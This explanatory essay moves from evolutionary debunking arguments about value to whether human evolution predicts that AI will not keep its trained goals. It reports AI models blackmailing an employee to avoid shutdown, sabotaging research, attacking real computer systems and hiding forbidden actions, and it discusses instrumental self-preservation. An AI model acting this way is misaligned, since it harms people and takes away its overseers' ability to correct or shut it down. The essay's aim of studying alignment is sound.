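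Even someone who cares only about having children may want to take different risks from those selection favours. Selection can favour a gamble in which each person's luck is separate over one in which everyone shares the same luck, even if the shared gamble gives each person more children on average. A person who wanted only to have as many children as possible would choose the shared gamble.

Siding with your own goals is hard because genes and culture helped form them. Stanovich worried about culture as well as genes, since a custom that is easy to copy can spread even if it does its followers no good. He proposed that people examine their desires and ask which ones they want to have, as smokers do when they wish they didn't crave cigarettes. Nobody can examine all their desires at once from the outside, so Stanovich borrowed the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who have to rebuild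 their ship at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others.

Stanovich was right that we can't work out what is good for a person from what would spread their genes, but the talk of rebellion is slightly misleading. A gene has no welfare, so a couple who use contraception don't harm their genes, and they aren't disobeying anyone. People also often resist one evolved desire because of another, as when a parent controls their temper out of love for a child.

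### Would you accept a replacement?

In 2022 the researcher Nate Soares proposed a thought experiment about how much people care about fitness. Someone offers to kill you now and use your atoms to make a being that does everything it can to raise the inclusive fitness of your genes. Most people would presumably be horrified, but if you valued only inclusive fitness, this would be close to the best offer anyone could make you.

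Refusing to die so that your genes can spread shows that something else you care about outweighs their spread. You may still give their spread some weight, just as someone can love music and still refuse to die so that a machine can play it forever.

Soares also asked two questions that don't involve dying. Would you give up your enjoyment of beautiful sights if some mechanical reasoning served every useful purpose that enjoyment serves, and you stayed just as attractive to partners? Would nearly everything you value about your children disappear if they somehow went on living without genes? People who answer no to both seem to care about beauty and their children, and not just about how caring helped their ancestors reproduce.

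None of these answers shows that people are right to value what they do. A defender of fitness could say that those who refuse the offer have failed to see what we ought to value, and the thought experiment can't rule that out because it is only evidence about what we do value. But the thought experiment does make the defender's claim harder to accept, because people would have to welcome something they find horrible based on an argument with a missing step.

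### Does a value's origin undermine it?

Evolution might discredit our values even if it can't justify them. Selection favoured parents who loved their children because such parents left more descendants, and we can give this explanation without saying whether children are worth loving. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, used this idea to argue against realism, the view that some things are good or bad independently of all our attitudes towards them. A realist might say that cruelty would still be wrong even if everyone approved of it after careful thought.

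Street's first premise is that selection has greatly influenced what people value. We may inherit an unreflective pull towards helping those who help us, which chimpanzees seem to feel too. Such pulls influence our judgements, though we don't inherit the judgement that we ought to repay kindness. If we had evolved more like lions, men might feel called upon to kill other men's children, and women might not hold it against them. Street admits that this premise is partly speculative. If it is roughly true, realists have to explain how selection's influence relates to the independent truths they believe in.

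If selection's influence on our values is unrelated to what is really valuable, we would need remarkable luck to end up with the right values. Street compares this to sailing for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide your course. For example, if selection had made our answers to 20 yes-or-no questions about value as likely to be wrong as right, and the answers were independent, we would have only about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 right. Realists might reply that people have corrected many of their errors by reflection. Street answers that we can only test some values against others, so if most of them are wrong, we are relying on bad judgements to correct the rest.

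Suppose our values are related to independent truths about value because selection favoured ancestors who could perceive those truths. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and argues that a rival explains the facts better. Noticing a fire clearly helps an animal survive, but it is unclear why noticing an independent moral truth would, since such a truth cannot physically harm the animal. According to the rival hypothesis, parents who felt that they should feed their children did feed them, and so left more descendants, whether or not it was true that they should.

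The rival account makes fewer assumptions than the idea that we evolved to perceive moral truth, and it explains more. People everywhere tend to favour their own group over outsiders, which many of us now think is wrong. Selection could have favoured this tendency because it directed help to relatives and to people likely to return it. An ability to perceive moral truth can't explain why we tend towards a false moral view. Realists therefore have to accept either a weaker biological explanation or the conclusion that most of our values are probably wrong.

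Pain looks like a counterexample to Street's view that value depends on our attitudes, because it seems bad whatever we think about it. Street points to patients who, after certain drugs or operations, report feeling the same sensation as before but no longer minding it. If the sensation is no longer bad for them, its badness depended on their minding it. A realist could accept this and still hold that a sensation someone minds is bad for them whatever anyone *judges* about it. Whether pain supports Street's case therefore depends on whether realism requires value to be independent of all our attitudes or only of our judgments.

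### How do realists reply?

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, accepts that realists have to explain why our beliefs about value match the truth. Usually, when two things match, one causes or constitutes the other. According to the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010), Enoch uses a third explanation, in which something else accounts for both, as two clocks may agree because the same person set them.

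Enoch's third factor is survival. If survival is at least somewhat good, things that promote it are good to that extent. Selection has also made us think well of them. Our beliefs about value therefore tend to match the truth, although neither causes the other. The match can be imperfect, but if enough of our starting values are roughly right, we can use them to correct others, such as the bias against outsiders.

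Enoch's reply depends mainly on the assumption that survival is good. Street objects that replies of this kind beg the question, because selection would have led us to believe that survival was good whether or not it was. Enoch doesn't try to derive the assumption from evolution, so he avoids Spencer's mistake. But someone who already doubts all their values has no reason to grant it. In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) tries to do without such an assumption. He argues that realists can accept one side of the dilemma if a certain claim about value is true and the other side if it is false, so the dilemma gives them no new worry. This argument is more careful, but realists who can't tell whether that claim is true still won't know whether their values are sound.

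Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, agrees that it looks suspicious to assume the values in question, but argues that Street's challenge proves too much. If we may trust our values only when we have a reason that doesn't depend on any of them, we should apply the same rule to our senses. We can check our eyes against our ears, but we can't check all our senses without relying on at least one of them. And if we couldn't trust our senses, we would have no reason to believe in evolution, which Street's argument depends on.

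Street could instead claim that evolution gives us positive evidence that our values are wrong. Vavova replies that we would then need to know that the values selection favours differ from the true ones. Selection may have favoured suspicion of people who look different, for example, but we can say that this misled us only because we already believe racism is wrong. If we set aside all our moral beliefs, morality could be about anything, so we can't tell whether selection led us towards or away from it. The 2% figure has the same weakness, because it assumes that each answer was as likely to be wrong as right.

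One response is that we sometimes give up a belief without knowing the truth. If you learned that your belief about a distant city's population came from the spin of a roulette wheel, you would drop it. But you know that roulette wheels have nothing to do with populations, and you know roughly how large cities can be. It is unclear whether we can know anything similar about selection and moral truth after setting aside all our moral beliefs.

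Vavova's objection seems to defeat the claim that, if realism is true, evolution shows most of our values to be false. But realists still have to explain how we come to know what is valuable. Vavova accepts that this may be a fair demand, but doesn't think it has much to do with evolution in particular. Street partly agrees, and writes that any good scientific explanation of our values would create the same dilemma.

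### What if value depends on the valuer?

Street concludes that nothing was valuable until creatures evolved that valued things, because what is valuable depends on such attitudes. On this view, that dependence explains why our values roughly match the truth about value. People can still be wrong about what is valuable. On one version of this view, a person has reason to do whatever their values would support once tested against one another and against the facts. So someone who treats outsiders badly is mistaken if the attitude behind this treatment would not survive the test.

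The main drawback of the view is that so much depends on the values a person starts with. If someone's cruelty fitted with everything else they cared about, and they still endorsed it after full reflection, they would not be mistaken about their reasons. Other people could condemn and stop that person, but only on the basis of their own values. Street has accepted consequences of this kind in later work, while many realists see them as a reason to reject the view.

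Fitness has no special authority under either position. If Street is right, the spread of your genes matters only as far as your own values would support it on reflection, even though selection helped produce those values. If realists are right, it matters only if some independent truth makes it matter, and we can't learn from biology whether there is one.

In *Good as Usual* (2025), the philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that we know many truths about value that are independent of our minds. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, objects that knowing what we ought to do, if that means knowing a fact, doesn't settle what to do. If you learned that you ought to have as many descendants as possible, you could still ask whether to do it, much as Moore asked whether more evolved conduct was better. Some philosophers would reply that anyone who can ask this hasn't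 really accepted the "ought".

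## Does human evolution show that AI will not keep the goals it is trained for?

Natural selection favoured genes that spread, yet most people care little about spreading their genes. Some AI researchers take this as a warning that companies may train an AI system for one purpose and end up with a system that pursues another.

Modern AI systems are neural networks whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers choose a training criterion, a way of scoring what the system does, and a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the score. A language model such as Anthropic's Claude first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Further training teaches it to answer questions, use software tools and behave well.

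### A weak argument and a strong one

The argument became prominent in 2022. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, pointed out that natural selection had applied a simple criterion, inclusive fitness, for a very long time, and that people still don't pursue it. His colleague Nate Soares predicted a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities would suddenly spread to many new areas but the good behaviour it had learned in training would not. Human abilities had grown from making stone tools to landing on the Moon without any matching growth in people's concern for fitness.

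Yudkowsky and Soares gave a fuller version in chapter 4 of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the chapter challenges the hope that developers can get friendly AI by repeatedly selecting for friendly responses. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares gave the example of our taste for sugar and fat, which served our ancestors well until people invented fast food and Oreos. He expects the helpfulness of today's AIs to break down similarly once new technology gives them more options. The book calls the link between training and the resulting goals "complicated, unpredictable to engineers in advance, and possibly not predictable in principle".

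The weak version of the argument runs:

1. Natural selection favoured whatever raised fitness.
2. It produced people who care about other things.
3. AI training also favours whatever scores well on a criterion.
4. Therefore, a trained AI may end up with goals other than that criterion.

The strong version concludes that a trained AI *will*, by default, have goals other than those it was trained for, and that the results will be disastrous. This requires three further premises. The first is that the gap between fitness and human desires comes from something that AI training shares with natural selection. The second is that a similar gap in the AI stays hidden until the AI is too capable for anyone to correct. The third is that an AI with different goals would be dangerous, which human evolution can't establish.

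*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a 2026 essay, accepts the weak version of the argument and rejects the strong one. This seems the right place to start, because a single case shows that something can happen, but we can't infer how often to expect it unless we know why it happened.

### Did selection fail with humans at all?

One reply, from Cannell, is that our huge population shows that evolution solved its version of the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its designers intended. If so, the comparison with evolution should reassure us about AI.

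*The Evolution Argument Sucks* similarly argues that most people do want their genes to spread, in the sense that they want a future with many people like themselves in it. Wanting to pass on only the molecules would be pointless even in terms of fitness. An animal could easily carry several extra copies of its DNA in every cell without being fitter, because it would have no more descendants with its traits. The essay adds that a stronger desire for children might have left people with less time for the work that led to industry and a larger population.

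A commenter replied that nobody could measure whether industry depended on a weaker desire for children. But we can count births, and people have far more children than they would by chance and far fewer than they could. The commenter would probably say that an AI with a similar relationship to its training criterion is misaligned, but regarded this as a matter of interpretation.

Population size is also the wrong evidence for what people want. It grew mainly because fewer children died, and parents wanted their children to live for the children's own sake. Suppose a company trains an AI to improve patients' health, but the AI ends up wanting patients to thank it. Health might improve for years, since healthy patients are grateful, and the company's results would not reveal that the AI had the wrong goal. The difference between the two goals would matter once the AI found an easier way to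 get thanks.

Still, people's desires are related to fitness. Most people want children and go to great trouble for them. Humans are therefore a better example of a mind that keeps wanting several things after they stop correlating with the criterion that shaped it than of a mind whose goals have nothing to do with that criterion.

### Genomes and weights

Selection changes genomes, while AI training changes the network itself. The human genome has about three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes of data, but an adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections. Genes can't set each connection individually, which is one reason they are unlikely to specify an abstract goal such as inclusive fitness.

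*The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares the genome to the choices developers make before training starts, such as the size and layout of the network. Nobody expects these choices alone to produce a well-behaved AI. Some people care a great deal about having descendants, so a brain can hold that goal even if no genome can guarantee it. Natural selection's failure to instill the goal through genes is therefore very weak evidence that developers, who can adjust the AI's equivalent of a brain, will fail to instill the goals they train for.

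Adjusting the weights directly solves one problem, but training can still respond only to what a network does during training, and two networks with different goals may behave the same way then. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to play a simple video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the end. It could still jump over obstacles, but it had learned to go to the end of the level rather than to the coin.

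While the coin stayed at the end, an AI whose goal was to get the coin would have earned the same reward as one whose goal was to go right, so the reward gave training no basis for favouring either. If the coin had been somewhere else in 2% of the levels, an AI that always missed it there would have earned 2% less, and training could have acted on the difference. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in a small share of training levels considerably reduced the problem.

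Another commenter on the essay thought this was the real argument, and that it doesn't depend on evolution, which is one of several examples. A good score shows that a system has found some way of scoring well, but not which way, or what the system will do in new conditions. This seems a better basis for the weak conclusion than the comparison with genes, and it suggests a remedy, which is to vary the training conditions so that different goals lead to different scores. Developers can do that only for differences between goals that they think of or discover by testing.

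### What happens after selection has done its work?

People do most of their learning after selection has shaped their genes. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) gives this as the main reason to reject Soares's prediction. Pope assumes that a brain updates what it has learned twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times over a 20-year generation. Selection adjusts the genes once in that time.

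In most animals, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies. Humans pass some of what they learn on through culture. Pope estimates that culture accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times faster than genes do, even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns survives. On this account, human abilities grew rapidly because culture began to preserve some of the enormous amount of learning that had previously been lost.

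AI developers avoid wasting learning on this scale by putting most of their computing power into training one large network, rather than training millions of small ones briefly and deleting them. Pope argues that to repeat the human case, developers would have to build a separate learner inside the training process, give it billions of times more capacity to improve than the process outside it, and leave it unsupervised, with no mention of human values in what it learns from. That would be an inefficient and dangerous way to build a capable AI.

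The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that developers may still produce something similar. If AI systems help to design and train their successors, they will be doing much the same thing as people did when they learned to teach one another. Pope had already accepted that this could speed up progress, but expects the change to be less abrupt than the human one and easier to study as it happens. AI systems have since begun to do some of this work, so the disagreement is now about how much it speeds up progress.

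Mowshowitz also argued that human history must count as some evidence. If civilisation had taken millions of years to develop, and people had consciously pursued fitness throughout, we would surely be less worried about AI. We can use invented figures to illustrate where the two sides differ. Suppose we start with a 20% chance that learning systems in general are prone to a sharp left turn. If humans were certain to have one in that case, and had only a 5% chance of one otherwise, human history should raise our estimate to 83%. But if wasted learning and the arrival of culture would have produced the same history anyway, our estimate should stay at 20%.

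Pope's conclusion therefore depends on having the right explanation of human history. Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, objected that we don't understand well enough what happened with culture. Chimpanzees, whales and many birds also learn from their elders, but none has built a civilisation, so passing on some knowledge can't be the full explanation. Language, larger groups or some change in the brain may have mattered too. Pope is probably right that the human case gives little reason to expect a *sudden* jump in AI abilities, but the claim that it gives none is too confident.

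The same difference between inherited genes and later learning applies to the example of ice cream. Each child is a new learner, born with much the same tastes as its ancestors, and learns to like ice cream because it triggers those tastes. No individual learned what to eat on the savannah and then moved to a modern city. The example therefore shows an old reward function that kept rewarding sweetness after sweetness had stopped being a good guide to nutrition, rather than a learned goal that failed to carry over to new conditions.

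The closest parallel in AI is a company that keeps using a flawed reward on new systems after conditions have changed. The company could replace the reward, but nobody can revise a child's taste for sugar. Mowshowitz was not reassured, because if a system's goals depend so heavily on its particular training, and companies keep changing how they train, the next system's goals may be hard to predict. He seems right, although this makes careful study of each training method more useful than a comparison with evolution.

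### Does the criterion stay the same?

The traits that selection favours change with the environment, as the peppered moths showed. But developers who want a system to recognise pictures will reward correct answers throughout its training. Sotala, who treats fitness as a measure of selection and not its target, argues that if the comparison between evolution and AI training holds at all, such a system should be more likely than an animal to do what it was selected for.

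This works fairly well for a system with one narrow task. Language models go through several kinds of training, each with its own criterion. In pretraining, a model scores well by predicting text, including dishonest or foolish text. Later it may score well by giving answers that people rate highly, and then by writing programs that pass a test. A company may have a single goal, such as a helpful and honest assistant, but none of these scores measures exactly that.

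Developers can also choose a score that works badly. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe trying to select good training examples with a program that Anthropic used to rate answers. Those examples helped less than ones selected by a language model that was told what to look for. They suspect that the program's ratings poorly reflected how an AI should behave in the situations they were studying. Training on a score like this could teach a model the wrong thing even if the score stayed fixed for years.

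Constancy is therefore less of an advantage than Sotala suggests, though developers who check a criterion can correct it if they find that it is wrong.

### Breeders, designers and testing

The philosopher William MacAskill's main criticism of the book, made in 2025, was that no one supervised human evolution. He accepts that evolution is a good way to explain to beginners that a trained system won't automatically do what its trainer wanted in new conditions. But he thinks it is a poor guide to how hard the problem is, because nothing in evolution was trying to make people pursue fitness in unfamiliar environments. Developers can try to do the equivalent by putting an AI in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to bring out bad behaviour, and retraining it if it does badly. They can also look inside the network to some extent, and select against a desire for power, which natural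 selection often rewarded.

Jeremy Gillen, an AI safety researcher, replied that MacAskill had misdescribed the chapter and that his criticisms did not address what it says. If the chapter's point is that the path from training to goals is complicated, AI training doesn't have to resemble evolution in every way for the argument to work, so a list of differences is not enough to refute it. But the differences MacAskill lists still matter, because they affect how well developers can predict and correct what training produces. Even a complicated path is less dangerous if people can test the AI at every stage. It is still unclear whether tests on a weaker AI tell us enough about a stronger one, which may have options that no test could offer.

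Selective breeding is closer to AI training than natural selection is in this respect. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, suggested in 2022 that if someone carefully bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction, the people they bred would quite likely have those traits across the present range of human behaviour. He thought this might eventually fail, but perhaps only once their abilities were far beyond ours.

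Breeding has often worked this way. In 1959, Dmitry Belyaev and his colleagues in Siberia began breeding only the farm foxes that reacted most calmly to people. Within a few decades, most of the foxes sought out human company rather than just staying calm during a test.

Breeders also get results they didn't want. Chickens bred for fast growth have such large appetites that farmers have to restrict the food of the birds they keep for breeding, because they would otherwise become too fat to breed well. Farmers noticed the problem and could manage it because chickens are easy to control. Breeding therefore supports the weak argument but gives some reason to doubt the strong one, as long as the breeders stay in charge.

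In a thought experiment, Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, replaces selection with a designer called Ev, who lived 100,000 years ago and wanted humans to have high inclusive fitness. Ev gave them a powerful ability to learn during their lives and sensible inherited rewards, so that injury hurt, sugar tasted good and company was pleasant. Ev tested them on the savannah, adjusted the details and then left them alone. Their descendants invented artificial sweeteners and contraception, and grew fond of cartoon characters.

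The objection that evolution had no foresight does not apply to this story, because Ev had some and was still surprised. The story also does not rely on comparing genomes to weights, because Ev designed a learner and its rewards, which is how some developers may build future AI. But the argument assumes that future AI will keep learning from a built-in reward much as people do, which Byrnes expects but not everyone does. It also assumes that nobody intervenes later. If Ev had checked on the humans every few years and changed their tastes when they started making sweeteners, the outcome might have been different.

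Testing is now partly automatic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI systems to correct ten known kinds of bad behaviour in other models, such as deception and flattery. The best methods the AI systems found also worked on a test they had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods did better than those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

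No comparable process corrected the desires of early humans. But people already knew about each of the ten problems and could measure them. The book is mainly concerned with goals that would become apparent only when an AI became much more capable, which Chen and colleagues did not set out to study.

### What do trained models do?

In 2005, a broad comparison with evolution might have been among the best evidence available. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that this is no longer true, using the analogy of estimating deaths in a war. Before a war starts, we might reasonably base an estimate on the fact that most wars kill fewer than a million people. Once it is under way, even poor reports from the battlefield are better evidence than the average of past wars. We now have similarly direct evidence about AI, because researchers can train a model one way and see how it behaves in another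 setting.

The most detailed tests come from Anthropic, which in 2025 published experiments where AI models from several developers worked for fictional companies. In one, a model reads in the company's emails that an employee called Kyle is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. Some models, including Claude, threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle changed his plans. Other tests gave the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

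Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. Anthropic might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour while teaching Claude to behave well. Training for other skills might have had bad side effects. Or the training in good behaviour might have had gaps, so that Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They think the last explanation accounts for most of the problem. Nearly all of Claude's training in good behaviour consisted of conversations, whereas in the tests it used software tools to act on its own.

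They also suspect that Claude treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters often do in fiction. Their evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training an earlier form of the model on stories about well-behaved AI characters reduced the harmful behaviour, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

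They then tried several ways to correct the behaviour. The figures below are averages over the three kinds of test for versions of Claude Sonnet 4.

| Extra training | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 scenarios much like the tests, in which an AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that also discuss the AI's values | About 3% |
| The same, with about three times as much text | About 1% |
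| Conversations in which the AI advises people who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

The conversations about dilemmas contained about a tenth as much text as the 10,000 scenarios and looked much less like the tests, because in them a person had to make the decision. They also improved the model's behaviour more than the scenarios did in a separate, broader assessment. Training on examples close to the tests could raise the score without reducing misbehaviour much elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training.

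These results support the weak argument more directly than human evolution does. Training in conversation did not reliably carry over to work with tools, and training that nearly removed one kind of bad behaviour left others in place. The results are also evidence against the claim that developers can't influence what carries over. The team found a failure, worked out a likely cause and made changes that helped in quite different conditions. In another experiment, the improvement lasted through further training.

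The book's claim of unpredictability also gets some support, because Kutasov and colleagues call several of their findings surprising and do not fully understand why their methods work. They also say their tests can't rule out dangerous behaviour in other situations, and they don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) summarized Anthropic's experience less encouragingly in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in a narrow range of situations. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so the problem is no longer limited to fictional companies. The two accounts are compatible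 because *Teaching Claude Why* describes methods that worked unusually well in one investigation, while Lindsey describes how such training often goes.

Sometimes the effects of training spread too widely instead. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write computer code with hidden security flaws, and it began to give hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. OpenAI found patterns of activity inside such models that seem to correspond to a villainous character. Strengthening one of these patterns made the models behave worse, and weakening it made them behave better. A small amount of further training could reverse the change, even when the new examples were unrelated to the original bad ones.

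What a model learned earlier can also determine what it learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models different documents about how an AI should behave, and then trained them on identical examples. The models could end up with different values because the examples alone did not determine the result, just as the video game did not determine whether an AI would learn to seek the coin or the end of the level. But the researchers could steer the outcome by choosing the documents. Someone who knows about both the earlier training and the later examples can therefore predict a model's goals better than someone who knows only the examples.

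The strong conclusion looks wrong for today's systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) judged most language models of the time "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the incidents Lindsey mentions are a reason to be less confident even about current ones. We can't infer from human evolution or the experiments so far how a system much more capable than people would behave. But researchers can use the experiments to check whether their methods keep working as models improve, and would get some warning if the methods gradually stopped working.

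### Would AI acquire a will to live?

Heylighen expects AI to have no drive to preserve itself because, unlike living cells, it was never shaped by selection to maintain itself. This is a good reason to doubt that a language model has anything like hunger or the urge to breathe. But a model can still act to avoid being shut down, as some did in Anthropic's tests.

One possible source of this behaviour is human writing. Claude did not evolve by natural selection, but it learned from the books and letters of people who did, and most of them wanted to live. Anthropic argues that AI assistants behave in human-like ways by default. Claude once offered to deliver snacks to the company's staff in person, and said it would wear a blazer and tie. If a model can learn to talk as if it had a body, it can presumably also learn to talk or act as if it feared death. Stories about AI fighting for its survival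 would add to this tendency.

An AI might also try to preserve itself because it is pursuing other goals. In one of the blackmail tests, the model was instructed to serve American interests. It reasoned that it could not do so if it were shut down, so it had to prevent the shutdown. Similarly, a person who has never feared death for its own sake might still want to live long enough to finish a book. An AI could reason this way about almost any long-term task, whatever its origins. A model's written reasons are not always the real cause of its actions, but the argument applies to any system that cares enough about its task and sees no rule against defending itself.

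Neither source makes the behaviour permanent. After training on advice about ethical dilemmas, a model in the same situation considered blackmail and rejected it. It concluded that the company had the right to shut it down, even though this conflicted with its goal. If the AI was attached to its own survival, that attachment seems to have been much easier to change than thirst, which people can't get rid of by reading advice.

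Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that selection could still give AI systems a deeper drive. Lewontin's conditions aren't limited to living things. AI systems differ from one another, new versions resemble the ones they came from, and companies copy some and abandon others. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to favour systems that look after their own interests, including survival.

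Suppose that each month companies keep 95% of the AI systems that are hard to give up and 90% of the others, and replace the rest with copies of systems still in use. If the hard-to-give-up kind starts at 1% of all systems, it will make up 69% after 100 months. The calculation is the same as for the wary animals, and again it does not require the favoured kind to want anything. A system might be hard to give up because it works well, or because people have become fond of it. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025 but soon restored it for paying customers because many users protested.

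The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich dispute Hendrycks's conclusion. They argue that selection makes organisms selfish when no one controls which of them reproduce, and that the development of AI is more like domestication. People made dogs friendlier and more obedient than wolves by choosing which ones to breed. As long as people decide which AI systems to copy, selection should favour systems that people like and find useful. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI could become selfish if it began to reproduce and evolve without such control.

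Their comparison fits the present better, since AI companies decide which models to train and which to retire. Hendrycks worries that competition may leave them little choice. A company that prefers a more modest system may still have to sell the one that wins customers, and an army may feel unable to retire a weapon that its enemies would keep. A breeder under that pressure can still choose, but the traits that spread will depend more on the competition than on the breeder's preferences.

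Even selection without a breeder might not give each AI system a will to live. Selection favours whatever leads to more copies, and it has produced salmon that die after spawning and bees that die when they sting. A computer can copy a program in seconds, so losing one copy may hardly affect how many there are later. If AI systems evolved freely, they might care a great deal about being copied, or about protecting other copies, and very little about whether any one of them was switched off.
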